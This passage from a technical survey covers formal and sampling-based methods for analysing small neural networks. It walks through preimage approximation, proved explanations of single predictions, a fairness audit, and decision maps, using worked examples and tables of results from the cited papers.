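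A patch doesn't have to be rectangular. In one example, the researchers let each pixel in a jagged triangle on a stop sign take any value between its original brightness and white, to imitate a beam of sunlight.

Reaching 90% coverage doesn't rule out an attack, because the polytopes guarantee the answer only for fillings inside them. The remaining fillings may also be harmless, or a few of them may change the answer, and an attacker would look for those.

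#### A map of important pixels

The same computation can show which parts of an image matter. A common test is to cover part of the image and see whether the network's answer changes, but the result depends on what covers it. PREMAP2 instead accounts for every possible filling. The researchers moved a 4 × 4 patch across a speed-limit sign and estimated the share of fillings that preserve the answer at each position. The estimated share was slightly lower near the "5" than at the other positions.

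They also mapped how much work PREMAP2 needed at each position, and this map highlighted more of the area around the "5". They attribute this to the network being more nonlinear there, since other speed-limit signs differ only in the first digit. The map showed where the network makes its finest distinctions, even where hardly any random filling changes the answer.

To test such maps, they trained a network on pictures made of one traffic sign and three unrelated images, and checked whether the pixels ranked most important were in the sign's quadrant. On 20 pictures, the pixels ranked highest by volume were always in that quadrant. But in about a fifth of the explanations, no patch changed the answer, so there was no ranking. With computing time as a tiebreaker, PREMAP2 came close to SHAP, the best of the three feature-importance methods in the comparison.

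Those methods took at most a couple of seconds per image. PREMAP2 can take ten minutes per patch, and a 32 × 32 image has 64 patches. The volume map shows the estimated share, not the proved one, so an analyst could get a similar map by running the network on many random fillings, without computing any linear bounds.

#### Comparing groups of people

The fairness study tested whether networks that predict if a person has a high income still favored men when sex was not an input. A statistical model of the population gave the likelihood of each combination of inputs for men and for women. The researchers used it to compute the share of each group that the networks would classify as high-income, then compared the gap between the two shares with a threshold of 0.15.

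For a network with three inputs and two hidden units, the shares were 0.584 for women and 0.695 for men. The gap of 0.111 is below the threshold. PREMAP2 split both hidden units, so its lower and upper bounds were equal.

For a larger network, with five inputs and hidden layers of ten and five units, the share was between 0.511 and 0.532 for women and between 0.669 and 0.685 for men. The researchers concluded that this network always exceeds the threshold, but their average figures don't support that, because the smallest gap these bounds allow is 0.669 − 0.532 = 0.137, which is under 0.15. The largest is 0.174. An analyst can conclude only that the network favors men by at least about 14 percentage points, subject to sampling error. An earlier tool, ProbSpec, left a much wider range of 0.079 to 0.244 after ten minutes, while PREMAP2 took about half a minute per group.

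#### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Kotha and colleagues (2023) built INVPROP, a tool that computes only over-approximations. They applied it to a network with an extra score for outliers, meaning inputs unlike the training data. An over-approximation of the inputs that the network classifies as normal contains all of those inputs, so the network classifies every input outside it as an outlier but may classify inputs inside it either way.

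PREMAP2 adds an under-approximation, a region where the network is guaranteed to accept every input. On INVPROP's two-input example, it produced an over-approximation 1.1 times the size of the true set in 2.9 seconds and an under-approximation with 90% coverage in 6.9 seconds. INVPROP took 12 seconds on a graphics card to produce an over-approximation 1.14 times the size of the true set. Both kinds of approximation guarantee only how the network will classify an input, and the network may be wrong about which inputs are unusual.

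### Cutting the input space into boxes

An older approach, set inversion via interval analysis (SIVIA), needs only the range of outputs for a box of inputs. If the whole range is acceptable, the program keeps the box, and if none of it is, it discards the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half, stopping at a minimum size. The kept boxes under-approximate the set of inputs that lead to the chosen output, and the kept and undecided boxes together over-approximate it.

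In the worked network, for example, the box with x1 from 0.75 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.25 belongs to class A, because h1 is at least 0.5 throughout. No finite set of axis-aligned boxes exactly fits the slanted parts of the boundary, so each increase in precision adds more small boxes along the edge.

Marzari and colleagues use a similar procedure to count unsafe inputs. They use a verifier to check whether a box contains unsafe inputs, safe inputs or both, and cut the box in half if it contains both. In a small example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points were unsafe, a violation rate of 87.7%. The number of verifier calls soon becomes too large, so they also offer a randomized method that gives a lower bound on the rate with a known level of confidence.

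#### Feature relevance from set inversion

SIVIA becomes too expensive at around ten inputs. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, avoid this by varying one feature at a time and holding the others at their actual values. They find all the values of the feature that keep the output in a chosen range, and define

relevance = 1 − (length of those values) / (length of the feature's whole range).

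A feature that may take any value has a relevance of 0, and one that must stay within a narrow interval has a relevance near 1. The relevance is also set to 0 if no value gives the output.

At p = (0.9, 0.5) in the worked network, the answer stays A as long as x1 is at least 0.75, so x1 has a relevance of 0.75. The other feature, x2, can take any value, so its relevance is 0. At q, both features have a relevance of 0.6. The values of x2 that preserve the answer there form two intervals, from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.8 to 1, which testing small changes around q would not reveal.

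A network can still use a feature whose relevance is 0. If x1 drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the answer depends on x2. Varying one feature at a time cannot reveal such combinations.

Adam and Likas tested the method on a standard data set of iris flowers. For one flower of the species versicolor, petal length had a relevance of 0.70, sepal length 0.25, petal width 0.21 and sepal width 0. The network misclassified only one flower, also a versicolor. Changing any one of its four measurements could have corrected the error, so the fault lay in their combination rather than in a single odd measurement. A second network that learned the same task with eight hidden units instead of two produced quite different relevances. When the researchers added two features with random values, the network's outputs mostly did not depend on them.

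Adam and Likas also applied the method to each of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits. The relevant pixels were mainly on the strokes and their edges. Some were well away from the digit, which Adam and Likas did not explain.

### Preimages that are probably right

A method can be faster and return fewer pieces if it accepts a small risk of error. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced RF-ProVe, which works as follows:

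1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and record which ones have the wanted output.
2. Train many small decision trees to separate these inputs from the rest. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a box.
3. Take the boxes in which every sample has the wanted output.
4. If a box contains fewer than about 1,380 samples, test it on that many new ones. Discard it if any of them has a different output.

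The error limits determine the number of samples. If less than 99.5% of a box had the chosen output, the chance that 1,380 random points would all have it is below 0.995^1380, or about 0.1%. This limit applies to each box separately, so the chance that at least one of a hundred accepted boxes falls below 99.5% can be much higher.

The table compares RF-ProVe with PREMAP, with an exact method and with ε-ProVe, an earlier probabilistic method that uses a single tree. The target was 90% coverage, and the settings differed from those in the comparison with PREMAP2 above.

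| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Rejoining a formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 |
| Rejoining a formation | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
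| Rejoining a formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

On the harder task, RF-ProVe needed about a seventh as many pieces as PREMAP and covered more. About 3.4% of the inputs in the returned boxes did not lead to the chosen output when the extra test in step 4 was left out. Even 136 boxes are a lot for a person to read, but a program can use them.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses such boxes to repair networks that predict whether a controlled system, such as a robot arm, can stay safe from its current state. The program finds boxes of states that the network wrongly classifies as safe and trains the network on examples drawn from them. A verifier then checks the trained network, so errors in the boxes cannot weaken the final proof.

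For the robot arm, the verified network trained with the new method recognized 70% of the truly safe states on average, compared with 49% when training used single counterexamples found by an attack. The average time fell from 7,955 seconds to 1,732. Random sampling from the whole state space did not produce a verified network within 5,000 steps. For a pole on a cart, the new method was faster, but its network recognized a slightly smaller share of the safe states, 45.0% compared with 45.9%. Clement and colleagues attribute the smaller share to the upright boxes, which fit that system's curved boundaries poorly.

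### The inverse set of a single unit

A preimage can also be defined for the activation of a hidden unit. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, define a unit's inverse set as all natural-looking images that bring its activation into a chosen range. They can't calculate this set for a deep network, so they sample from it. A second network generates images, and an optimization procedure makes them as different from one another as possible while keeping the activation in range.

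The chosen activation range affects what a unit appears to respond to. One hidden unit in CaffeNet, an image classifier, was already known as a face detector. Most images generated for activations from 170 to 200 showed human faces. Dogs' faces appeared at 260 to 300, which suggests that the unit responds more strongly to furry faces. For the "volcano" output unit, images generated for higher activations had more lava and smoke, and some images showed lava flowing through water but no volcano.

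The intersection of several inverse sets contains the inputs that satisfy all their conditions at once. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán generated images that gave both "monastery" and "toilet seat" a score between 40 and 50. They also generated images that combined a high score for "toilet seat" with strong activation of the face unit, and a face appeared in the middle.

If each set is a polytope, finding the intersection only requires joining the lists of inequalities. In the worked network, h1 and h2 are each at least 0.4 on 18% of the square, but both are at least 0.4 on only 1% of it, a triangle with p at one corner.

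The procedure gives no guarantee about the images it generates. It can miss whole parts of an inverse set, and what looks natural depends on the network that generates the images.

### What a volume means

The share of the input box that a preimage fills is the probability of the chosen output only if all inputs in the box are equally likely. The share also depends on the box, even when the network stays the same. Region A fills 31% of the unit square, but 62.5% of the half where x1 is above 0.5. If nearly all real inputs had x1 below 0.5, the network would hardly ever output A.

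Volume is especially misleading for whole images. Choosing every pixel at random almost always produces something like television static, so a class could fill most of the pixel space without containing many recognizable pictures. High dimensions also make volume misleading. Shrinking a 784-dimensional box by 1% along each side leaves only 0.04% of its original volume, so a network could be wrong about everything in the smaller box and still be right on 99.96% of the whole. The RF-ProVe paper leaves image data out of its tests, partly on the grounds that such data is less meaningful for safety analysis than the inputs of a control system.

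PREMAP2 lets the user weight inputs so that likely or important ones count for more. The weights change the estimated shares but don't affect the proof that every input in a polytope leads to the chosen output. In one test on a dark photograph of a traffic sign, the researchers gave less weight to patches brighter than anything in the photograph. The resulting map put even less emphasis on the area outside the sign.

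This works only if enough samples fall where the weights are high. PREMAP2 checks this with the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight. For the dark photograph, the effective sample size was at least 30% of the actual number of samples. In the fairness study it was only 4% to 7%, even after the researchers had narrowed the input ranges to raise it. Weights that favored natural photographs would be much harder to use, because the user would need a formula for how natural an image is, and uniform samples would almost never land on an image with a high weight.

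## Explaining one prediction with a region and a proof

A preimage contains every input that leads to a chosen answer. Explaining the answer for one patient or one photograph requires only a region around that input and a proof that the network gives the same answer throughout the region. A rule taken from a single polytope provides such a region, but the region ends where the network's formula changes, even if the answer stays the same. Other methods allow the region to span many polytopes.

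### Fixed features, boxes and formulas

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, treat several kinds of explanation as versions of one idea. A space explanation of a class is a logical formula over the input features that guarantees the class: whenever an input within the allowed range satisfies the formula, the network assigns it to that class. The kinds differ in what the formula may contain:

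- An abductive explanation fixes some features at the values they have in the input and leaves the others free. It is minimal if freeing any one of the fixed features would break the guarantee.
- An interval explanation gives each feature its own interval, so the region is a box.
- A general space explanation may also relate features to one another.

In the worked network, fixing x1 is enough to explain the answer A at p = (0.9, 0.5). Score A is never below 2x1 − 1, which is 0.8 here, so x2 can take any value without changing the answer. The region is the vertical line through p.

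At q = (0.7, 0.1), fixing either feature alone does not guarantee the network's answer. Raising x2 to 0.5 while x1 stays at 0.7 changes the answer to B, and so does lowering x1 to 0 while x2 stays at 0.1. The abductive explanation must therefore fix both features, so the region is a single point and the user learns only that the network gave this answer to this input.

An interval explanation does better at q. The answer is A throughout the box with x1 from 0.7 to 1 and x2 below 0.2. This box has an area of 0.06, and no larger box around q guarantees A. The relation x1 − x2 > 0.5 also guarantees A. It covers a triangle with an area of 0.125 that contains the box, and it shows that the answer depends on the difference between the two features.

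Kolárik and colleagues give an example with three features, each between 0 and 4. For one input, the abductive explanation is a line, which has no volume. An interval explanation of the same prediction covers 19% of the input space, and the formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4 covers half of it.

### Finding the features to fix

The standard algorithm for abductive explanations tests one feature at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
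2. Free one feature, in addition to any that are already free.
3. Ask a verifier whether some values of the free features change the answer.
4. If none do, leave the feature free. If some do, fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough to make the result minimal, because if freeing a feature breaks the guarantee early on, it would also break it later, when more features are free. The algorithm needs one verifier call per feature, or 784 for a standard digit image, and the calls become harder as more features are freed. A binary search can test features in groups instead, which saves calls when the final explanation is small.

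Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, use this algorithm but let each free feature change only by up to a chosen amount ε. They argue that allowing every possible input is neither necessary nor realistic. The choice of ε can change the explanation completely, as it does at q:

- With ε = 0.04, x1 − x2 never falls below 0.52, so the answer is always A and no feature needs fixing.
- With ε = 0.08, the program has to fix one feature, and either will do. If it tests x1 first, it frees x1 and has to keep x2. If it tests x2 first, it keeps x1.
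- With ε = 0.2, it has to fix both.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect on a handwritten 0. With ε at 1% of the brightness range, every pixel was irrelevant, and fewer pixels were irrelevant at larger values. They suggest colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it is irrelevant, so that a user can see all the explanations at once and choose a range that suits the application.

VeriX tests the least sensitive pixels first to keep explanations small. It measures sensitivity by setting a pixel to zero or inverting its brightness and recording how much the predicted class's score changes. The table compares this order with a random one, and VeriX with two sampling-based methods. It also includes a version of VeriX that uses DeepPoly instead of an exact verifier. The experiments set ε to 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

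| Method | Pixels, digits | Seconds, digits | Pixels, signs | Seconds, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive first | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| VeriX with DeepPoly | 331 | 106 | 385 | 858 |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

When DeepPoly can't determine whether a pixel can be left out, VeriX keeps it in the explanation. This makes the explanation larger than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Anchors gives no such guarantee. Wu and colleagues tested 100 of its explanations for each data set by replacing the rest of the image with parts of other images 1,000 times. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of the digit explanations and 15 of the sign explanations.

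VeriX's digit explanations include many dark background pixels as well as the strokes. For a 2, some of these pixels have to stay dark because the network might otherwise classify the digit as a 0 or a 3. Each pixel in an explanation also comes with a counterexample that the verifier found when it tried to let that pixel vary. The counterexample is an altered image that the network classifies differently, so it shows users which other class the pixel helps to rule out.

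### Making the search faster

VeriX took almost three minutes per digit and 14 minutes per traffic sign on fairly small networks. Several methods can reduce this time.

#### Shrinking the network

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) run most of the checks on a smaller network, which they build by merging hidden units that behave similarly and widening the output ranges enough to cover the resulting error. If fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction in the smaller network, it also guarantees it in the original.

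A failed check on the smaller network doesn't prove that the check would fail on the original, so the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original network's answer changes too, the feature has to stay in the explanation. If not, the program splits some of the merged units and repeats the check.

In a simplified example, the network has three features and two classes. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the winning score lies between 46 and 55 and the other between 15 and 22. Merging three hidden units widens these ranges to 31 to 59 and 12 to 28. They still don't overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that features 2 and 3 guarantee the prediction. With only feature 3 fixed, the merged network's ranges do overlap. Merging two units instead of three gives ranges of 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that feature 3 alone guarantees the prediction.

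This approach produces the same explanation as the standard algorithm if both run to the end. It reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and from 23,504 to 10,235 for traffic signs, which is still nearly three hours. A user can stop early and still have a valid explanation, although it may contain unnecessary pixels. With time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds for the three data sets, explanations from this approach averaged 204, 308 and 231 pixels, compared with 409, 449 and 502 for the standard algorithm.

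#### Freeing many features at once

A program can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. At q with ε = 0.08, either feature can vary alone without changing the answer, but varying both together can change it.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with linear bounds. The program computes an affine formula that is never less than another class's score minus the predicted class's score. As long as this formula stays at or below zero, the other class can't win. The formula is usually negative at the input itself, so it has some room to rise. Each feature can raise it by at most a certain amount by moving within its range. The program can free any group of features for which these amounts add up to no more than the formula's distance below zero at the input. If there are several other classes, the group has to meet this condition for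 each of them.

At q the budget is 0.1 and each feature costs 0.08, so the program can free only one of them.

FAME adds features to the group starting with those that affect the bounds least. It then recomputes the bounds, assuming that only a limited number of the remaining features vary. The tighter bounds may let it free more features. Finally, it tests the remaining features one by one. The table compares FAME with VeriX+, a later version of VeriX that tests features in groups.

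| Network | VeriX+, pixels | Seconds | FAME, pixels | Seconds | FAME then VeriX+, pixels | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 225 | 9 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 6 | 114 | 34 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5 | 333 | 9 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7 | 322 | 138 |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. FAME's explanations aren't guaranteed to be minimal, but they can be smaller than VeriX+'s minimal ones. A minimal set is one from which nothing can be removed, and a different set may have fewer features. The networks were small, and the fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten units. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a small residual network, which has connections that skip layers, and believe these are the first formal explanations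 for such a complex architecture.

#### Helping the solver

The other two methods keep the original network and make each check easier, partly by leaving the solver fewer undecided ReLU units.

Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, cut a feature's range in half and check each half separately. Suppose that, to explain p, the program fixes x1 at 0.9 and frees x2. Over the whole range of x2, each hidden unit may be on or off. But h1 is always on in the lower half and h2 is always on in the upper half, so each half has only one undecided unit. Queiroz and colleagues prove that checking both halves gives the same result as checking the whole range.

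They tested this domain slicing on five data sets, cutting up to three features chosen at random. For networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, it reduced the total time from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds on heart-disease data but increased it from 387 to 460 seconds on a data set about cars. For networks with two hidden layers, it increased the total time on every data set. Each extra feature doubles the number of pieces, so slicing saves time only when the cuts settle enough units.

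Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, first try to free a feature with interval arithmetic and call the exact solver only if that fails. The intervals still help then, because they determine the state of many units before the solver runs. On their largest network for 64-pixel digits, the total time for 180 images fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. On a small network that classifies sonar signals, the total time rose from 6 to 13 seconds, because the original checks were already quick and computing the intervals took more time than it saved.

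### Turning a proof into a region

All these methods return a list of features to fix. Labbaf and colleagues use Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to extract a region with a more general shape from the solver's proof. The proof shows that the answer can't change at one input, but its reasoning usually applies to other inputs too.

The statements "Anna is in Paris, wearing a red coat" and "Anna is in Japan, visiting a friend" can't both be true. An interpolant is a third statement that follows from the first, contradicts the second and refers only to what they have in common. These two share only Anna's location, so an interpolant can't mention the coat or the friend. "Anna is in France", "Anna is in Europe" and "Anna is not in Japan" are all interpolants. Logicians call the first of these three the strongest, because it rules out the most possibilities, and the last the weakest.

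To explain why the network answers A at q, interpolation starts from two statements. The first is "the input is q". The second describes the network, limits the features to their range and adds that the answer is not A. These contradict each other because the network answers A at q. They share only the input features, so any interpolant is a formula about those features. The interpolant is a space explanation because it is true at q, as it follows from the first statement, and excludes every input with a different answer, as it contradicts the second.

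For the worked network, the proof can go as follows:

1. If the answer is not A, then h1 + h2 is at most 0.5.
2. h2 is never negative, so h1 is at most 0.5.
3. h1 is never less than x1 − x2, so x1 − x2 is at most 0.5.
4. At q, x1 − x2 is 0.6, which is a contradiction.

The proof uses only the difference between the feature values. The strong interpolant, x1 − x2 ≥ 0.6, keeps the information about q that the proof uses, and its region has an area of 0.08. The weak interpolant, x1 − x2 > 0.5, includes every point that contradicts step 3. Its region has an area of 0.125 and extends to the decision boundary. An interpolant between the two, such as x1 − x2 ≥ 0.55, gives a region with an area of about 0.101.

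In a larger network, the solver has to check many combinations of units being on and off. Each combination can add inequalities to the interpolant, so the formula may be much longer than one line. But the method needs only one solver call, however many features there are. It can also start from an existing abductive or interval explanation, and the new region always contains the old one.

### Merging and intersecting regions

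Labbaf and colleagues point out that because space explanations are logical formulas, users can combine them. Joining two formulas with "or" merges their regions, and joining them with "and" gives the overlap.

For instance, x1 − x2 > 0.5 explains the answer at q, and x1 > 0.75 explains the answer at p. Joining them with "or" gives a formula that guarantees A on an area of 0.281, which is 90% of region A. Adding "or x1 + x2 > 1.5" covers the rest, so three short explanations describe the whole region. A list of inequalities without "or" couldn't do this, because region A isn't convex.

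Joining the first two formulas with "and" gives a region with an area of 0.094, where every input has two independent reasons for being in class A. An intersection can also narrow an explanation to the cases a user cares about, such as patients over 60. Explanations of two different classes cannot overlap, because each guarantees its own class.

### Experiments on medical data and digits

Labbaf and colleagues tested their tool, SpEXplAIn, on three networks. The first is the heart-attack network, which has 13 features and 50 hidden units. The second has three hidden layers and uses 15 features to assign people to one of seven obesity levels. The third has 200 hidden units and recognizes handwritten digits. The table gives averages for the heart-attack network. A feature is relaxed if the explanation doesn't fix it at a single value.

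| Explanation | Features relaxed | Inequalities or equations | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval, from the abductive one | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant, from the patient's data | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolant, from the abductive one | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Interpolant, from the interval one | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

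(The last two rows appear to count only the final call, not the calls that produced the starting explanation.)

Interpolation from the patient's own data was the fastest method and relaxed every feature, but its formulas were about six times as long as abductive explanations. When Labbaf and colleagues compared its regions with the interval method's boxes for the same patient, each consistently included inputs that the other left out. They wrote the interval method themselves, because the existing one worked only for decision trees, and they limited how often it could try to widen an interval. Allowing more attempts might produce larger boxes.

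The strength of the interpolant greatly affected how many features were relaxed. The strongest of five settings relaxed none on any data set, so its explanations were single points. The second strongest relaxed 97% of features for heart attacks, 72% for obesity and all of them for digits. The other three settings relaxed every feature on every data set. The weakest setting gave the longest formulas, with an average of 67,331 inequalities for a digit.

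The program can shorten a formula by deleting inequalities that the proof doesn't need. Each deletion also enlarges the region, because the formula then rules out fewer inputs. A quick version deletes the inequalities that the solver didn't use, and a full version continues until it can't delete any more. Another strategy, called Capture, widens only a few chosen features and fixes the others. The next table uses the second-weakest setting. Each data set had a two-hour limit for all its explanations together.

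| Strategy | Heart: inequalities | Seconds | Obesity: inequalities | Seconds | Digits: inequalities | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 51.0 | 0.04 | 46.1 | 0.30 | 209.0 | 10.4 |
| All features, quick reduction | 38.8 | 0.56 | 41.7 | 35.4 | timed out | – |
| All features, full reduction | 6.4 | 7.95 | timed out | – | timed out | – |
| Two features | 61.2 | 0.04 | 59.1 | 0.33 | 938.9 | 9.65 |
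| Two features, quick reduction | 47.0 | 0.09 | 41.9 | 1.15 | 834.7 | 47.1 |
| Two features, full reduction | 9.4 | 2.52 | timed out | – | timed out | – |

Full reduction made the heart-attack formulas short enough to read, but it took about 200 times as long as finding them. It timed out on the other two networks, so their formulas, which most needed shortening, stayed long. Capture's formulas are easier to reduce, but they apply only on a slice and must also list all the fixed features.

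On one such slice, the network predicted high risk for older patients with lower blood pressure. This is surprising because doctors usually treat high blood pressure as the warning sign, though Labbaf and colleagues write that some of the relations they found resemble real-world phenomena. The formula is a proven fact about the network, and a doctor could use it to question what the network learned.

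Labbaf and colleagues also compared how their interpolation method and VeriX scale with input and network size. VeriX's running time rose steeply as digit images went from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, while interpolation's stayed fairly stable. Adding hidden layers slowed interpolation more than it slowed VeriX. They attribute this to their general-purpose solver, which is not optimized for neural networks.

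### Reading a formula through its shape

In *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks*, Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues call the formulas for these networks "complex and unreadable". They compute simple geometric facts about the regions instead of shortening the formulas.

One is the longest straight segment that fits inside the region. The program picks random pairs of points on the region's surface and keeps the pair that is furthest apart. For one patient, the segment for age and cholesterol was

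cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096 × age, for age between 0.3 and 1,

with both features scaled to run from 0 to 1. This is much shorter than the original formula, and the network gives the same answer everywhere on the segment, provided the other features stay the same.

In the worked network, the longest segment in the triangle x1 − x2 > 0.5 runs along its slanted side, from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5). It correctly shows how much x2 can rise when x1 rises. But the region x1 > 0.75 is a rectangle, and its longest segments are its two diagonals, which suggest a relation between x1 and x2 even though x2 has no effect on the guarantee. Leopardi and colleagues ignore the segment when a region is nearly round, because its direction then means little, but this rule would not exclude a long rectangle.

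For digits, they find the point in the region closest to a completely black image. This darkest version of the digit shows which pixels have to stay bright. Strong interpolants gave dense, recognizable digits and weak ones gave sparse, fuzzy images, so they consider the strong ones more suitable for pictures. But a strong interpolant's region is smaller, so its darkest image has to stay closer to the original, and a clear picture may just mean that the explanation covers few other images.

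Their third measure is volume, which they estimate by testing random points. Volume lets a user compare two explanations even when neither contains the other or when they are for different patients. For the heart-attack network, the average region filled 0.35% of the input space with the weak setting, 0.034% with the middle one and 0.00077% with the strong one. With ten million points, the estimate had an error of about 1% and took 97 seconds.

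### One explanation among many

An explanation's guarantee covers the features it leaves free, but doesn't ensure that the explanation lists every feature the network uses. Wu and colleagues suggest that VeriX could reveal bias in a skin-disease classifier if a patient's skin tone appeared in the explanation. But the network may still use skin tone if it doesn't appear. At q with ε = 0.08, the program can return x1 alone, although the network uses x2 just as much and the program would have returned x2 alone with a different feature order.

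Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, give an example in which the order of testing features also affects the size of the explanation. Their network has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the program tests the third feature first, it frees that feature and has to keep the other two. If it tests the third feature last, it keeps only that one. Both explanations are minimal, but the first is twice as large as the second.

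Finding the smallest explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one, so Bassan and Katz estimate how much larger a minimal explanation is than the smallest. Every explanation must include any feature that can change the prediction on its own. If two features can change it only together, every explanation must include at least one of them. Counting these cases gives a lower limit on the size of any explanation. If the limit is 5 and a minimal explanation has 7 features, it is at most 1.4 times as large as the smallest.

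The usual way to get small explanations is to test unimportant features first. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because the explanation is supposed to reveal which features are important. FAME doesn't need an order in advance, but it chooses features greedily as it goes and still returns only one of the possible explanations. A user can be sure that the network's answer doesn't depend on a feature within the stated range only by checking that the feature appears in no minimal explanation, and there can be far too many of these to list.

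Even a minimal explanation is hard to use if it lists 181 pixels. Labbaf and colleagues recommend trying several interpolation settings, reducing the results and looking at a few features at a time. Bassan and Katz propose bundles, which are sets of related features that the program fixes or frees together. Bundles shorten the list and reduce the number of verifier calls, and the guarantee still holds. But the explanation is less precise, because the program has to fix a whole bundle even if only one feature in it matters.

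## Sampled pictures and measurements of large image classifiers

Researchers have proved explanations mostly for small networks, and a single explanation can take minutes or hours. For larger image classifiers, they often work without proof, running the network on many chosen inputs and drawing or measuring what they find. This can miss whatever lies between the samples, but it allows comparisons between whole networks.

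### How a decision map works

A decision map is a two-dimensional picture of a classifier's answers across a data set. A program makes one in four steps:

1. Project the data to a plane, so that each image becomes a dot. The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep similar images close together.
2. Learn an inverse projection, which turns any point on the plane back into an image. This is often a second neural network that learns to reproduce each image from the position of its dot.
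3. Divide the plane into a grid of pixels, and use the inverse projection to generate an image for each pixel.
4. Run the classifier on every generated image, and color the pixel by the answer.

A decision map can bend to pass near thousands of images, whereas an exact slice is flat. The bending distorts distances, so a wide band of color on the map may be narrow in the input space. Away from the dots, the colors show the classifier's predictions for generated images, which may not resemble any in the data.

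### Why two maps of one classifier can disagree

Wang and Telea, in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, examined how much of the input space decision maps cover. They compared three methods, DBM, SDBM and DeepView. They began with iris flowers described by three features so they could plot the generated points in 3D. With every method, the points formed a surface running through the data. The lines between colors on the map show where this surface crosses the true decision boundary. The map does not show how the classifier labels points off the surface.

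For data with more features, Wang and Telea estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points spreads out locally. They counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variation among the 120 nearest neighbors of each generated point. Handwritten digits have an intrinsic dimension of about 53 by this measure. The points generated by DBM and SDBM had a dimension of exactly 2 almost everywhere. DeepView averaged 2.2, with higher values near the data, but those also fell close to 2 when they zoomed in.

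The three methods produce no surfaces that fill a space. This was worth checking even though the map itself is flat, because some curves are so crinkled that they fill a square, and similar surfaces can fill a space.

The worked network has two inputs, so its equivalent of a decision map is a line drawn through the unit square. If the data include (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1), both in class A, a straight line between them passes through A, B and A again, while a line that detours through (1, 0.5) stays in A. Both lines show the network's classifications correctly, but class A appears to have two parts on the straight line and only one on the detour.

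Wang and Telea saw the same kind of disagreement on the iris data. A decision tree assigned one species to two separate regions, and only the DBM map showed both.

### ShapDBM

A map can also be wrong at the data points. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) measured map accuracy, the share of images whose dot lands on a pixel colored for the class the network predicts for that image. A perfect map would score 100% even for a poor classifier.

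Their method, ShapDBM, changes the first step by projecting each image's Shapley values instead of its pixels. Shapley values estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's output. Two photographs of a 2 in different colors have very different pixels, but their Shapley values may be similar if the network treats them alike. The inverse projection still generates images, so the classifier can run on them.

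| Data set | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, from pixels | Map accuracy, from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| Four kinds of photograph (CIFAR-4) | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

On house numbers, the ordinary map showed small, scattered patches of color. A viewer would have concluded that the classifier performed badly, although it was right 95.3% of the time. The Shapley map had larger and better separated areas.

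Neither map worked for CIFAR-4, which consists of airplanes, cats, deer and ships. The two maps found only 19% and 16% of the airplanes, and the generated images did not resemble the originals. An early attempt with the full ten-class data set, CIFAR-10, gave map accuracies below 20%. Watkin and colleagues argue that poor reconstructions are not a problem, because they let the map show how the classifier behaves further from the data. But the colors then show how the network classifies blurs, which is of little use to someone who wants to know how it classifies photographs.

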